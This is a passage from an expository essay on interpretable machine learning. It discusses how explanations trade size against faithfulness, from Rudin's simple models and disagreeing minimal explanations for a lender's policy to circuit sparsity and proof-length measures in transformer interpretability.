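Jaakkola and colleagues also explain how to use their method on a classifier, which is to run the classifier on every combination of features and search for formulas that match its answers. Because the data then include every case, the formulas cannot overfit, and any error is a real disagreement with the classifier. But the credit data have 68 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. In practice one would have to sample applicants, and the result would again depend on the population they came from. Jaakkola and colleagues report no measurements of this kind.

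### Whether the trade-off can be avoided

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and one that matches it perfectly could replace the model. She recommended using a simple model from the start and called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features. Her examples include a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

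Semenova, Rudin and Parr later worked out when to expect such models. They define the Rashomon set as all the models in a large class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. If this set is large, and every model in the class has a simple model close to it, the set is likely to contain a simple model.

A larger set of simple models can be more likely to include an accurate one. Suppose that 1% of the models in a class are accurate enough and that the class includes 500 simple models. If the simple models were a random sample of the class, the chance that none of them was accurate enough would be about 0.7%. Real simple models are not a random sample, so the argument depends on the condition about closeness. That condition fails for the lamp, where every formula that leaves out a switch is equally useless, however many such formulas there are.

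The credit and breast cancer results fit Rudin's view, since formulas of six and eight symbols came within about three percentage points of the lowest error cited. Using a simple model also removes the problem of faithfulness, because the model is its own explanation. But this only helps people who are free to choose the model. If a bank used a neural network to refuse someone a loan, an equally accurate rule list may not give the reason for that refusal, and might have approved the loan.

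### Equally small explanations that disagree

The three smallest reasons for accepting an applicant with p, q and r all true are exactly faithful, but each leaves out a fact that the other two include. The number of smallest reasons grows quickly with the number of facts. If a lender required any five of nine facts, an applicant with all nine would have 126 smallest reasons, and two of them could share only one fact.

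Approximations of the whole policy disagree in the same way. Six formulas of five symbols match the lender on seven of the eight combinations. For example, "p and (q or r)" implies that nobody gets a loan without p, "q and (p or r)" implies the same about q, and "p or (q and r)" implies that p alone is enough. The lender treats all three facts alike, so each formula misrepresents their importance. All six have the same size and average faithfulness, so neither measure gives a reason to choose one over another.

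A program that minimises size will return whichever of these explanations it finds first. A dishonest lender could deliberately choose one that hides a sensitive feature. If q depended on the applicant's postcode, the lender could tell every applicant for whom all three facts hold that they got the loan because of p and r. This would be true and as short as possible, but it would conceal that postcodes matter. Izza and colleagues mention research on checking whether a sensitive feature occurs in any explanation of a decision, a problem that is computationally hard in general.

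*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests whether small language models can find sufficient reasons. It counts an answer as correct if it matches any irreducible sufficient reason, and records how much longer the answer is than the shortest one. This is a fair way to score a program, but a person who sees only one reason cannot tell that there were others. For the applicant with all three facts, "any two of these would have been enough" is longer than any single reason but tells her much more.

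### Size and faithfulness inside neural networks

The measures so far compare outputs, but two systems with identical outputs can work differently. One program might apply the lender's policy by counting "yes" answers, and another by checking each pair of facts. The DNF formula matches both programs' outputs on all eight combinations, but it describes only the second program's procedure. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the computations inside a neural network, so they want an explanation to match the network's procedure as well as its outputs.

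In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, with most connections fixed at zero. For each of several simple tasks, such as choosing the right symbol to close a quotation in code, they then removed as much of the network as they could while it still performed well enough. What remained is called a circuit, and they judged a network more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections.

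Networks with fewer connections had smaller circuits but were less capable. Larger networks achieved a better combination of circuit size and capability, though Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections. They also examined some circuits by hand and found parts that corresponded to recognisable concepts. A count of connections cannot show this correspondence, but identifying it relies on the judgement of experts who were looking for such concepts.

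Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) measured understanding by the length of proofs. They trained small transformers to find the largest of a few numbers and proved lower limits on their accuracy. Running the network on every input proves such a limit without any understanding of how the network works, but for four numbers from 0 to 63, that means about 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use some description of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. If the description leaves something out, the proof must allow for the worst case in the missing part, so it guarantees lower accuracy.

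Proofs about a network's behavior make unfaithfulness measurable without relying on anyone's opinion. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. They also found that small deviations between each part of a network and its simplified description are a serious obstacle. The worst-case effects of these deviations add up until the guarantee is weak, even when the deviations hardly matter in practice. Shortening a proof therefore weakens its guarantee partly because worst cases add up, not because the account of the mechanism is mistaken.

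Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, use minimum description length to choose among explanations of a network. They look for the shortest explanation whose error stays below a threshold that the user sets. They do not let a shorter explanation make up for a longer list of exceptions, because researchers have complete access to the network. The error must be low for every part that the explanation describes, so getting the final outputs right is not enough.

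They also divide an explanation's complexity into two parts, the length of the description of the network's components and connections, and the difficulty of relating those components to ideas people already have. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if the description shrinks by at least as much as the difficulty grows. By this rule, the counting operator AtLeast2 is worth using for the lender's policy if the difficulty of learning it is no greater than the five symbols it saves, assuming one can measure both in the same unit.

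Nobody has a reliable measure of how much a reader gains from a shorter explanation. Gauderis and colleagues prove that every shorter description is an improvement if the code for writing descriptions ranks them by length in the same order as people would rank them by ease of interpretation. The proof assumes that the code meets this condition, but a designer would most like to know whether it does. Gauderis and colleagues suggest designing the code around features that researchers expect to help, such as sparsity, and argue that the patterns a successful network relies on will often be ones that people understand. They call this a conjecture, and their paper does not test it on readers.
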